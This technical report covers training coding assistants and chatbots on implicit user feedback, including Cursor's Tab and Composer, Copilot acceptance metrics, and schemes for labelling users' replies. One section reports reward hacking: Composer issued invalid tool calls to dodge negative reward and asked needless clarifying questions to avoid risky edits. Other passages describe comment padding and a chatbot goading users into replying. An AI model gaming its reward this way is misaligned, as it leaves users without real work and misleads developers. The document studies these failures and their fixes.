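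The threshold can also depend on length. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, reward an accepted suggestion for every character saved. They also give every suggestion shown a penalty of α per character for reading it and a fixed penalty of β for glancing at it. Showing a suggestion of L characters is therefore worthwhile when p, the probability of acceptance, is above α + β/L. With their default penalties, that is about 10% for five characters and 8% for twenty. But when they timed nine people typing, the delay from looking at a suggestion didn't depend on its length. It was about 10 milliseconds if the suggestion matched what the person meant to type and 50 if it didn't. Those were short completions of ordinary sentences, and ten lines of code surely take longer to check than one. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's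 size and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

### The policy gradient and the need for fresh data

The reward says which outcomes are good, and the policy gradient turns it into changes to the model. In its standard form it is

∇J(θ) = average of [ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a given s) ]

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did (a particular suggestion, or silence), R is the reward, and π is the probability the policy gave to that action. θ is the model's internal numbers, and J is the average reward. ∇ means the direction in which to change θ to increase the quantity written after it. Training therefore makes each action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one, in proportion to the size of the reward.

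Suppose Tab makes the same suggestion in 100 similar situations and users accept 20. The rewards add up to 20 × 0.75 − 80 × 0.25 = −5, so the suggestion becomes less likely. With 30 acceptances, they add up to +5 and it becomes more likely. Showing no suggestion has a reward of zero, but it becomes more likely as poor suggestions become less likely. The model never has to output an estimate of the probability of acceptance.

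The formula averages over actions that the current policy takes. An update changes how the policy behaves, so the old logs contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new version would make. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step. This gives it on-policy data, meaning data from the same version that it is training. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), most developers of coding agents still mainly extract feedback from past logs and use it in a later round of training.

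The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Users were interrupted less often without losing useful code. However, the training rewarded acceptance, and Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the accepted code was still there a day later.

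RLinf's engineers reproduced the method on a small open model and raised its score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. They didn't have enough real users, so they used another language model to supply the scores. Their result supports the training procedure, but they did not test how good users' reactions are as a signal.

### Why acceptance alone is a poor target

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts accepted and retained characters, meaning text that a user accepts and doesn't later delete.

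Mozannar and colleagues demonstrated the bias towards short suggestions directly. They trained a model on Copilot's logs to predict acceptance, then used it to score every possible beginning of the correct solution to each of 164 programming problems, from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the whole solution. When the prompt contained a line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring beginning ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was the first token alone. This makes sense because a user is more likely to accept one word than ten lines, but a one-token suggestion is useless to the user.

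Rewarding length causes the opposite problem. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions, and the model learned to pad its code with comments. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments.

Even a rising acceptance rate with longer suggestions needs care. For next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code, GitHub compared each of three releases with the version then in use:

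| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The last column is the product of the first two. November has the highest acceptance rate, but April has by far the most accepted suggestions. GitHub deliberately made the May model suggest less often because some developers had complained of too many suggestions. Others wanted more. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, concluded that no single default could satisfy everyone, and Copilot now offers low, medium and high settings. A single threshold learned from all users' clicks will not suit either group especially well.

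### Cursor Composer: retraining an agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out a whole request by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor extended Tab's method to Composer in 2026. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer fairly well but not the person who directs the agent and reacts to its work.

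Each cycle has four stages:

1. Collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, and convert users' responses into rewards.
2. Adjust the model's weights.
3. Run the new version on a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse. One of these is CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' sessions, as Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains.
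4. Release the new version if it passes, and start again.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or close to it. The third stage matters because user rewards are noisy, and a version can earn higher rewards while losing an ability that few users needed during that cycle.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Users may also complain less about a faster agent even if its code is no better.

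*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor measures similar outcomes when it tests the software around its models. The company's "Keep Rate" is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain after fixed intervals. If 150 of an agent's 200 lines remain at a check, the rate is 75%. Cursor also uses a language model to check the user's next message for signs of success, such as moving on to another feature, or failure, such as pasting in an error report.

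### Two reward hacks and their repairs

Composer found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Both resemble Tab's option of silence, except that nobody had intended them.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, presumably because it looked like a technical fault. This meant that Composer could avoid the negative reward for failing a task by issuing a broken call, and it learned to do so on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

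The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward on code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful. If someone asks for a command to remove old accounts, an agent should find out what "old" means. But the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses containing edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, though it hasn't published the new formula.

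Both hacks follow from how Tab's reward is calculated. If attempting a task has a negative expected reward, any action worth zero is better. Developers should list everything a model can do that isn't scored, including errors, refusals, questions and very short answers, then decide what reward each should get and track how often it occurs. Penalizing every question would be a mistake because it would push the agent to start editing before the request was clear.

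Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object. That is partly right, but it was a chart of editing rates that exposed the needless questions, and a team that watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. User signals also haven't replaced simulated training at Cursor, which used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the later Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, some of them with software tests as the reward.

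### Learning from what users change

An edit contains more information than an acceptance because it shows what the user wanted instead. For example, a user might add the missing condition to the faulty database command from earlier in this report. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on such edits.

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the corrected command. This works well if users fix everything, but if they stop at "good enough", the model learns to do the same.
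- A preference pair marks the corrected command as better than the original. This requires only that the edit was an improvement, and DPO can learn from it.
- An edit cost counts how much the user changed, and reinforcement learning then tries to reduce it.

The amount of text changed is the crudest of the three. Adding the condition takes a few words but prevents the loss of every account, while renaming variables throughout a file changes far more text and may matter only to the user who did it.

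Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods, and two combinations of them, on summaries and emails. Language models simulated the users, each with hidden preferences such as "brief" or "second person narrative". A "strong" user edited the text to meet every preference, while a "weak" one edited it to meet only some. The table shows how much editing a strong user still had to do after training, on average, relative to the length of the answer, so lower is better.

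| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

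Supervised fine-tuning on summaries helped a lot when the edits were thorough but barely helped when they were partial. DPO did well on emails but made one set of summaries worse than they were without training. The last method started with all three trained models and increasingly used whichever had needed the least editing so far. It never did badly, but its worst result was at most slightly better than the worst from training on both at once.

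These simulated users always edited towards a fixed preference. Real people tolerate small faults, run out of time and leave text unedited because they haven't read it. A trial with human users is still to come.

The timing of edits matters as well. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, finished code changes submitted for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested no change. Pull requests don't record the order in which people made their changes, the attempts they abandoned or nearly all the moments when the code was best left alone. GitHub got better results from recordings of staff volunteers editing code, and found that a smaller set of good recordings worked better than a larger, less carefully chosen one.

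### Reply length and other proxies in conversation

A conversation has no suggestions to accept or edited files to check, so researchers have looked for other signals. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to the public. They tested several ways to label a message as good, including whether the user replied, whether the reply had at least 20 words, and whether it had at least five words and a classifier detected joy in it. They also tried other lengths and measures of sentiment. For each signal, they trained a model to predict the label, had the chatbot generate 20 possible responses, and picked the one the model scored highest.

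Crowdworkers then compared the chosen responses with those of the original chatbot. The second column shows the percentage of comparisons the chosen response won, minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal | Net wins | Controversial responses | Unfriendly responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
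| Joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any user reply at all made the chatbot more provocative, and people liked it no better. Pang and colleagues suggest it may have been goading users into answering. Selecting for long replies increased people's preference for the chatbot the most but also made it more unfriendly, perhaps because angry people write at length. Selecting for joy in users' replies did well on all three measures, although the researchers caution that avoiding controversy could also mean avoiding serious subjects. Most of the signals also led the chatbot to ask for information more often, which keeps a conversation going whether or not the user enjoys it.

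### Testing whether an action tracks lasting satisfaction

Before training on a user action, a developer needs a separate measure of whether users were better off. One option is to ask a random sample of them. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen et al., 2025) collects satisfaction ratings from users of coding agents, trains a model to predict those ratings, and combines the real ratings with the predictions to compare agents. The same data can show which logged actions predict satisfaction. Developers can also use later measures, such as whether, after a month, the code is still in use or the user still uses the product. Meta's researchers, for example, checked heart reactions against retention.

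A correlation between acceptance and return visits across all users can be misleading. Suppose heavy coders accept 40% of suggestions and 90% of them return the next month, while occasional coders accept 20% and half return. Acceptance will correlate with return visits overall even if it makes no difference within either group. This is a realistic worry. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026), a study of tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, found that continued use was associated more with how much they coded than with their demographics. Comparisons should be between similar users doing similar work, or between one user's good and bad sessions.

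The stronger test is an experiment in which randomly chosen users get a version that makes the action more frequent, while the others keep the old one. After several weeks, the two groups are compared to see whether the separate measure rose too. If acceptance goes up while retained code and satisfaction stay flat, the model has learned only to get its suggestions accepted.

Developers should choose in advance which measure will decide a comparison, because with a dozen measures one will probably improve by chance. In one comparison in the Copilot report, the new combined model cut dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of measures tested. Accepted and retained characters also fell slightly, but not significantly. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026),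 a blog post about the same project, reports significant improvements in user satisfaction. The post may be relying on a different measure, and knowing which one would help developers decide whether to train on dismissals.

User satisfaction can be misleading, since people may happily return to a chatbot that flatters them. Where accuracy matters, someone qualified should also check a sample of the answers that users accepted, kept or came back for.

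## Sorting users' replies into categories of feedback

A user's written reply can explain what was wrong with a response, as "I asked for JavaScript" does, while deleting a suggestion gives no reason. Developers have to sort such replies into categories to count them or train on them. Researchers have proposed several schemes, which classify even ordinary replies differently. For example, one scheme classifies "Can you make it longer?" as a sign of progress and another classifies it as a complaint.

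To compare them, suppose a user asks for an invitation to a party on 14 June, and the chatbot writes one for 15 June.

### Corrections, questions and praise

One of the simplest schemes comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024), and Liu and colleagues later used it for their own annotations. It has four categories of negative feedback and one of positive feedback:

- Rephrasing: the user repeats the request in the same or different words, such as "Please write an invitation for the 14th of June."
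- Pointing out an error with a correction: "No, the party is on the 14th."
- Pointing out an error without a correction: "That's wrong."
- Asking for clarification: the user asks for something they expected the answer to include, or asks the model to confirm it, such as "Are you sure that's the right day?"
- Praise: "Thank you!"

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted categories that a reader could recognise from the text without guessing how the user felt. They took their four negative categories from a 2023 study by Petrak and colleagues of how people respond to a dialogue system's errors, and added one for praise. They dropped another of Petrak's categories, "ignore and continue", which covers users who carry on as if the error hadn't happened. Such replies contain no feedback, and recognising them requires first marking the error in the model's answer, which the researchers hadn't done.

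Without that category, the scheme misses errors that users let pass, and these may be common. In 100 conversations with the Self-Feeding Chatbot, the 2019 small-talk program, annotators found 48 errors but only 11 instances of feedback. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the answers were good.

The instructions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their labelling model also partly reflect the older scheme. They introduce all five categories as responses to errors, although praise usually follows a good answer. A developer who reuses the instructions should reword that line.

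When a user rephrases a request, the original answer and the answer to the new wording can form a preference pair for training, if the second answer was better.

Requests for clarification are harder to use, because they suggest the answer was incomplete but on the right track. They are also common. Of 101 instances of feedback one of the researchers labelled by hand, 37 were rephrasings, 24 were requests for clarification, 18 were corrections, 13 pointed out an error without correcting it and 9 were praise. Counting clarifications as negative gives 92 negative instances and 9 positive, while leaving them out gives 68 and 9.

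Requests for clarification can also be hard to tell apart from new questions. One user told a chatbot they wanted to know how it worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The labelling model classified this as a request for clarification, but the researchers considered it a new request.

### Grounding acts

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, sort messages by how they affect mutual understanding. "Grounding" is a term from linguistics for the work people do to establish that they understand each other. The researchers label the assistant's messages as well as the user's, and give each message one of seven acts:

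- Next turn: the expected next step in the conversation, such as answering a question.
- Acknowledgement: a statement of understanding, such as "I see."
- Follow-up: a request that builds on the previous message, such as "Can you make it longer?"
- Clarification: a question or explanation that settles what someone meant.
- Overresponse: a message that provides more than the other side reasonably asked for.
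- Repair: a direct correction of a misunderstanding, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python."
- Reformulation: a restatement of the request with the same meaning.

An eighth act, the restart, occurs when a user starts a new chat and repeats or corrects a request from the previous 30 minutes. Among users with more than one session in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, 10.7% of sessions were restarts. A scheme based only on the next message misses these, and the abandoned chat appears to have ended normally.

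Misunderstandings also tend to cluster. In WildChat, 12% of turns were repairs or reformulations, but the share rose to 30% among turns that directly followed one. A high count of corrections may therefore come from a few conversations that went badly.

Liu and colleagues state that five of the seven acts correspond to Don-Yehiya's five categories, and that the other two, next turns and follow-ups, aren't feedback. But the match is loose, partly because Shaikh and colleagues found one of the five, the overresponse, in 45% of the assistants' messages but almost never in users' messages. "That's wrong" also has no exact counterpart among the acts, because a repair includes the correction. And "I see" shows that a user understood the answer but not that they liked it.

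### Reasons for satisfaction and dissatisfaction

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, adapted from a method called SPUR (Lin and colleagues, 2024). SPUR starts with conversations that have thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and repeatedly prompts GPT-4 to work out what satisfied users' messages have in common and what dissatisfied users' messages have in common. The columns below are separate lists, so the entries in a row aren't opposites.

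| Signs of satisfaction | Signs of dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| Gratitude: thanks or compliments the assistant | Negative feedback: expresses frustration, annoyance or anger |
| Learning: shows interest in something new and useful | Revision: asks for a revised answer, or keeps asking similar questions |
| Compliance: follows the assistant's suggestions | Factual error: points out a mistake or contradiction |
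| Praise: uses enthusiastic words or emojis | Unrealistic expectation: won't accept what the assistant can't do |
| Personal details: shares more about themselves | No engagement: doesn't respond to the assistant's questions |
| Humour: jokes with the assistant or challenges it playfully | Ignored: implies that the answer missed the request entirely |
| Acknowledgement: confirms understanding or agreement | Lower quality: finds the service worse than before or elsewhere |
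| Positive closure: ends on a good note without asking for more | Insufficient detail: wants more specific information |
| Getting there: finds the answer better but not yet good enough | Style: wants a different format, tone or length |

A message can have several labels from both columns. It also gets exactly one label for its place in the conversation (feedback, refinement, new topic or continuation).

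Two of the scheme's eighteen categories accounted for most of the dissatisfaction labels that human annotators assigned. "Revision" made up 50.4% of these labels and "factual error" 18.6%, while "no engagement" made up 0.2% and "lower quality" none. "Revision" is one of the vaguest categories, since it covers necessary corrections, optional changes and repeated questions.

Some of the other signs are weak evidence of how good the answer was. For example, users may share personal details because their problem requires it. "Unrealistic expectation" puts the fault on the user, so a developer shouldn't treat it like a factual error. This category also needs regular review, because a request that was unrealistic for one model may be easy for the next.

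Researchers have used lists like these to produce scores and verdicts. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts a dissatisfaction score from a satisfaction score to get a number between −100 and 100. SPUR has no neutral verdict, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) treats scores within a band around zero as neutral. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), the model lists the matching signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, then gives one overall verdict. A developer who keeps only the score or verdict cannot tell what the user objected to.

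*BoRP* (2026) instead uses a five-point scale of acceptance. Total rejection scores 1, and an explicit obstacle in the conversation scores 2. A neutral reply or an unrelated change of subject scores 3. A related question that builds on the answer scores 4, even without praise, and strong praise scores 5.

### Follow-up questions in search

Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Satisfaction*, studied Cue:, a conversational search engine from the Korean company Naver. They analysed 250 exchanges from a lab study and found 18 patterns in users' follow-up queries. Seven describe why the user continued:

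- to clarify the original query
- to explore the same general topic
- to understand something in the response
- to narrow the question down
- to see the information in another form, such as a table or photos
- to verify it
- to react to the response, with approval or displeasure

The classifier sorts users' replies into twelve actions. Users can change the original query by excluding, adding or substituting a condition. They can respond to the answer by asking for another format, checking it, criticising it, affirming it or requesting additional information. They can also ask for opinions or related information, make an unrelated request, or chat casually. The researchers extended the list after finding real queries that didn't fit.

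Each query gets one motivation and one action. If several actions fit, the classifier picks the earliest on a fixed list, which puts changes to the query before reactions to the answer. This order can hide complaints. In one of their examples, the researchers label "Not robot vacuums, but dishwashers!" as adding or specifying a condition, while under Don-Yehiya's scheme it would be an error with a correction.

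Kim and colleagues then compared the patterns with satisfaction ratings for 2,061 real exchanges, given by eight trained evaluators rather than by the users. Satisfaction tended to be low when users clarified the query, reacted to the response, excluded or substituted a condition, or criticised the response. The researchers interpret requests for additional information as coming from users who were generally satisfied but needed more. They removed 239 exchanges in which the evaluators couldn't tell what the user wanted or judged that the engine had failed completely, so the sample lacks the worst answers.

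*Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) sorts users' replies into only two classes. A refinement is an attempt to fix a failure and counts as negative. A follow-up counts as positive, on the assumption that the user got what they wanted and moved on to something related. Kim's results support counting refinements as negative, since substituting a condition is much like a refinement.

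Treating follow-up questions as positive feedback is risky because it can reward incomplete answers. If a chatbot recommends a restaurant without giving its opening hours, the user will probably ask for them, and that question would count in the answer's favor. It would be safer to treat follow-ups as neutral until a comparison with users' own ratings shows otherwise.

### Fix, Spec and Null

Li and colleagues (2026) classify a remark by its relation to the original request, regardless of its tone. They check how many of the fully satisfactory answers have the property the user mentioned. Suppose only four possible invitations would fully satisfy the user. All four give the date as 14 June, and two mention a dress code. "It's on the 14th" fits all four, so it is a Fix, or needed correction. "Add a dress code" fits only two, so it is a Spec, or optional refinement. "Make it a wedding invitation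 instead" fits none, so it is a Null.

A language model sorts users' replies in two steps. It first splits the user's message into separate points, using the request and the answer as context. It then classifies each point on its own, given only the request and that point. Because nobody can list every satisfactory answer to a real request, the model instead judges whether a fully satisfactory answer could leave the point out. Its instructions state that a user's asking for something later doesn't prove that the original request required it, and that the model should choose Null when in doubt.

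Because the second step hides the answer, the model has to judge what the request required, but it can't check whether the answer had the fault. If the invitation did give the date as the 14th and the user misread it, "It's on the 14th" would still count as a Fix.

A reply is labeled Null if it names nothing to change. Both "That's wrong" and "Thank you!" are Null, so the scheme can't measure satisfaction.

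Li and colleagues applied it to WildFB, a set of real users' feedback taken from WildChat. One model labelled 19.4% of the points as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null, so Fixes made up about 31% of the points that weren't Null. A second model gave similar shares. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 study, a model judged about half of complaints relevant to every user, but that study asked a different question and judged whole complaints.

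### How the schemes correspond

The table applies each scheme's definitions to eight replies about the party invitation. The column for Kim and colleagues shows only the action. "Unclear" means the definitions don't determine how to classify the reply.

| Reply | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Shaikh and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Chugh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
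|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same request in other words | Rephrasing | Reformulation | Revision | Substituting a condition | Refinement | Fix, if it restates a requirement |
| "No, it's on the 14th." | Error with correction | Repair | Factual error | Criticising, or specifying a condition | Refinement | Fix |
| "That's wrong." | Error without correction | Repair, roughly | Negative feedback or factual error | Criticising | Refinement | Null |
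| "Are you sure?" | Clarification | Clarification | Unclear | Confirming | Unclear | Null |
| "Can you make it longer?" | Unclear | Follow-up | Style or revision | Adding a condition | Unclear | Spec |
| "Thank you!" | Praise | Acknowledgement, roughly | Gratitude | Affirming | Unclear | Null |
| "What food should I serve?" | Not feedback | Follow-up | Continuation only | Requesting related information | Follow-up | Null |
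| "What's the capital of Peru?" | Not feedback | Next turn | New topic only | Unrelated request | Unclear | Null |

The schemes agree most on outright corrections and least on requests for changes. Shaikh and colleagues use "Can you make it longer?" as their example of a follow-up, which suggests that the user has understood the answer and wants to build on it. Shi and colleagues treat a mismatch in length as a sign of dissatisfaction. Either reading could be right for a particular user, but Li and colleagues don't have to choose, because they label the request a Spec whether the user was pleased or annoyed.

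These differences can change an approval rate substantially. Suppose 100 replies consist of 10 thank-yous, 30 corrections, 40 related questions and 20 changes of subject. Under Don-Yehiya's scheme, 40 of these replies count as feedback, and 25% of those are positive. Under Chugh's scheme, the 40 related questions count as follow-ups, which are positive, and the 30 corrections count as refinements, so 57% of those 70 replies are positive even without counting the thank-yous. Approval rates from two companies are comparable only if both use the same categories and leave out the same replies.

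### One mixed reply under each scheme

Suppose the user answers the faulty invitation with "Great, but the date is wrong, and can you also write a poem?" The reply contains praise, a complaint and a new request.

| Scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Praise for "Great" and an error for the date; the poem isn't feedback |
| Liu and colleagues, with the same categories | Either praise or an error, depending on a fixed order of priority |
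| Shaikh and colleagues | Probably a repair |
| Shi and colleagues | Both praise and factual error |
| SPUR | One sign on each side, so the two may cancel out |
| *BoRP* | Probably 4 out of 5, since approval can outweigh a local correction |
| Kim and colleagues | Reacting to the response; criticising it |
| Chugh and colleagues | Refinement because of the date, or follow-up because of the poem |
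| Li and colleagues | Fix for the date; Null for the praise and the poem |

The same reply could therefore count as positive, negative or both. Several of the differences come from the rule for mixed messages. Kim and colleagues' list puts criticism before approval, so a message containing both counts as criticism. But if the classifier treated the poem as a condition added to the original query, that category would come before both, and the complaint would not be recorded.

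The same reply can fall into different categories even under schemes that share category names. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count an error as corrected if the user gives information about the error or how to fix it, so "The date is wrong" qualifies. Liu and colleagues describe the category as giving instructions on how to correct the answer. By that wording, the same reply points out an error without correcting it. A developer should write down which rule applies.

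Li and colleagues' result depends on the request. Here the user had given the date, so every satisfactory invitation must include it. If the user had never mentioned a date and the chatbot had made one up, a satisfactory invitation might have left a blank. The model would have had no way to get the right date, and shouldn't be trained to give that date for parties in general. The separate poem is a Null, but it would be a Spec if the user wanted a verse inside the invitation.

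### Choosing a scheme

Extra categories make labelling slower and cause more disagreements, so a distinction is worth keeping only if it would change what the developer does. Different purposes call for different schemes:

- To find out what is going wrong, start with Shi and colleagues' signs of dissatisfaction. Split "revision" into corrections and optional changes, and merge the categories that hardly ever occur.
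- To track satisfaction over time, use a score or a scale with a neutral point, and check it against ratings from the users themselves. Report the share of replies that contained no feedback, since it may change along with the score.
- To train on approval alone, Liu and colleagues' three-way version of Don-Yehiya's scheme is enough: positive, negative or no feedback. Decide in advance where requests for clarification go, and consider leaving them out.
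- To train on what users asked for, use Fix, Spec and Null, so that one person's wish for a dress code doesn't end up in everyone's invitations.
- To find out when the assistant should have asked a question before answering, use Shaikh and colleagues' acts and look for requests that users later had to repair. Include restarts if the logs show which sessions belong to the same user.
- For a search product, Kim and colleagues' patterns separate users who are changing a failed query from those who are exploring a topic.

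A developer with several of these purposes can combine schemes. For example, each point in a message could have one label for polarity and another for Fix, Spec or Null. "Great" would be positive and Null, while the complaint about the date would be negative and Fix.

Whichever scheme a developer chooses, it is better to split messages before labelling them. Liu and colleagues found few mixed messages, but they looked only for messages with more than one kind of feedback. They would not have counted a correction followed by a new request, which contains only one kind. If a user corrects an invitation and then asks for a poem, training on the whole message could teach the model to add poems to invitations. Storing the exact words behind each label, along with the request and the answer, also lets the developer relabel old conversations when the categories change.

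## Labelling conversation logs automatically and checking the labels

A popular chatbot receives far more messages than people can read, so developers use a language model to sort them into categories of feedback. The model makes mistakes, and the way to find them is to compare its labels with those of people who have read the same conversations. The usual procedure is:

1. Select conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, since a first message can't be a reaction to an answer. Draw them at random.
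2. Have someone read a few hundred of them and mark the exact words that contain feedback, with a category for each.
3. Have a second person label part of the sample without seeing the first person's labels, and measure how often the two agree.
4. Give a language model the same definitions and ask it for a quotation and a category for each piece of feedback.
5. Discard any output whose quotation doesn't appear in the user's messages or whose category isn't on the list.
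6. Compare the rest with the hand labels.
7. If the match is good enough, run the model on all the logs. Repeat the check when the chatbot, its users or the labelling model change.

Some of the hand labels should stay unused until the model and prompt have been chosen. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several models and prompt wordings against experts' labels and kept the best combination. This is sensible, but the winning score usually overstates the combination's accuracy a little, and only labels that weren't used to choose it can show by how much.

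### How far people agree

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) applied most of this procedure to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers took the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange and removed those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total. Rephrasings and requests for clarification made up 61 of the instances.

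A second annotator went through the first 100 conversations, of which 68 were usable. On whether there was feedback, the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 conversations, each finds feedback in 35, and they agree on 84. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.65. So a kappa like the one in this study can mean that two careful readers disagree about one conversation in six. In the study, when both annotators found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

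Liu and colleagues (2025) had two people label about 54 conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for feedback against no feedback and 0.74 for positive, negative or none, but only 0.60 for all five feedback categories plus "no feedback". If a model agrees with one person's labels much more than a second person does, it has probably learned the first person's labelling habits.

Kappa can be low even when people nearly always agree, if one label is rare. Suppose two people each find feedback in 5 of 100 messages, and 3 of those messages are the same. They agree on 96 of the 100 messages, but kappa is only 0.58. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports plain percentage agreement for this reason. Percentage agreement has the opposite weakness, because two people who never found feedback would agree perfectly. Publishing the full counts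 is better, because readers can then calculate either measure.

A model may agree with human annotators on artificial examples but much less on real ones. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether a revised answer had fixed the problem a user raised. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.81 for answers with planted errors, but only 0.24 for complaints from real conversations.

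### How common conversational feedback is

The 2024 study reports that about 30% of chats contain feedback. Its hand labels give 35% (77 of 223), but these cover only conversations with more than one exchange. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 334,319 of the million conversations continue past the first answer. The study's automatic extractor found feedback in 115,312 of those, which is 34% of the longer conversations and 11.5% of all conversations. A developer who expects feedback in a third of all chats would therefore overestimate how common it is in this dataset.

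Even that depends on the extractor's errors roughly cancelling out. The extractor also flagged 454 of the first 1,000 longer conversations, well above its rate for the whole collection. The beginning of the file may not be typical, so it is better to sample at random.

To see where in a conversation feedback occurs, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, one of which they later dropped. This table shows how many messages at each position contained feedback:

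| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

They conclude that feedback makes up more than half of users' later messages. The share in the LMSYS column is inflated because it covers only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The researchers chose the WildChat conversations at random, but there were only 34, and nearly half the messages came from long conversations. Later messages also come disproportionately from people who are still trying to get what they want, since satisfied users can stop.

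The WildChat figures are still surprisingly high. Shaikh and colleagues, using their own scheme, classified only 12% of turns in the same collection as repairs or reformulations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or a recommendation. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 25.2% of these replies in WildChat and 30.3% in ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. Part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues count requests for missing detail as feedback, and these usually aren't challenges or repairs. Any published rate should come with its definition of feedback and its denominator.

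Programmers complain more often. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents and found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The users were open-source developers who had chosen to publish their sessions, so other programmers may behave differently.

Praise is rare in most of these logs. It made up 9 of the 101 hand-labelled instances, and the extractor found about 15 negative examples for every positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that users have a more practical reason to correct a chatbot than to thank it, because a correction can get them a better answer.

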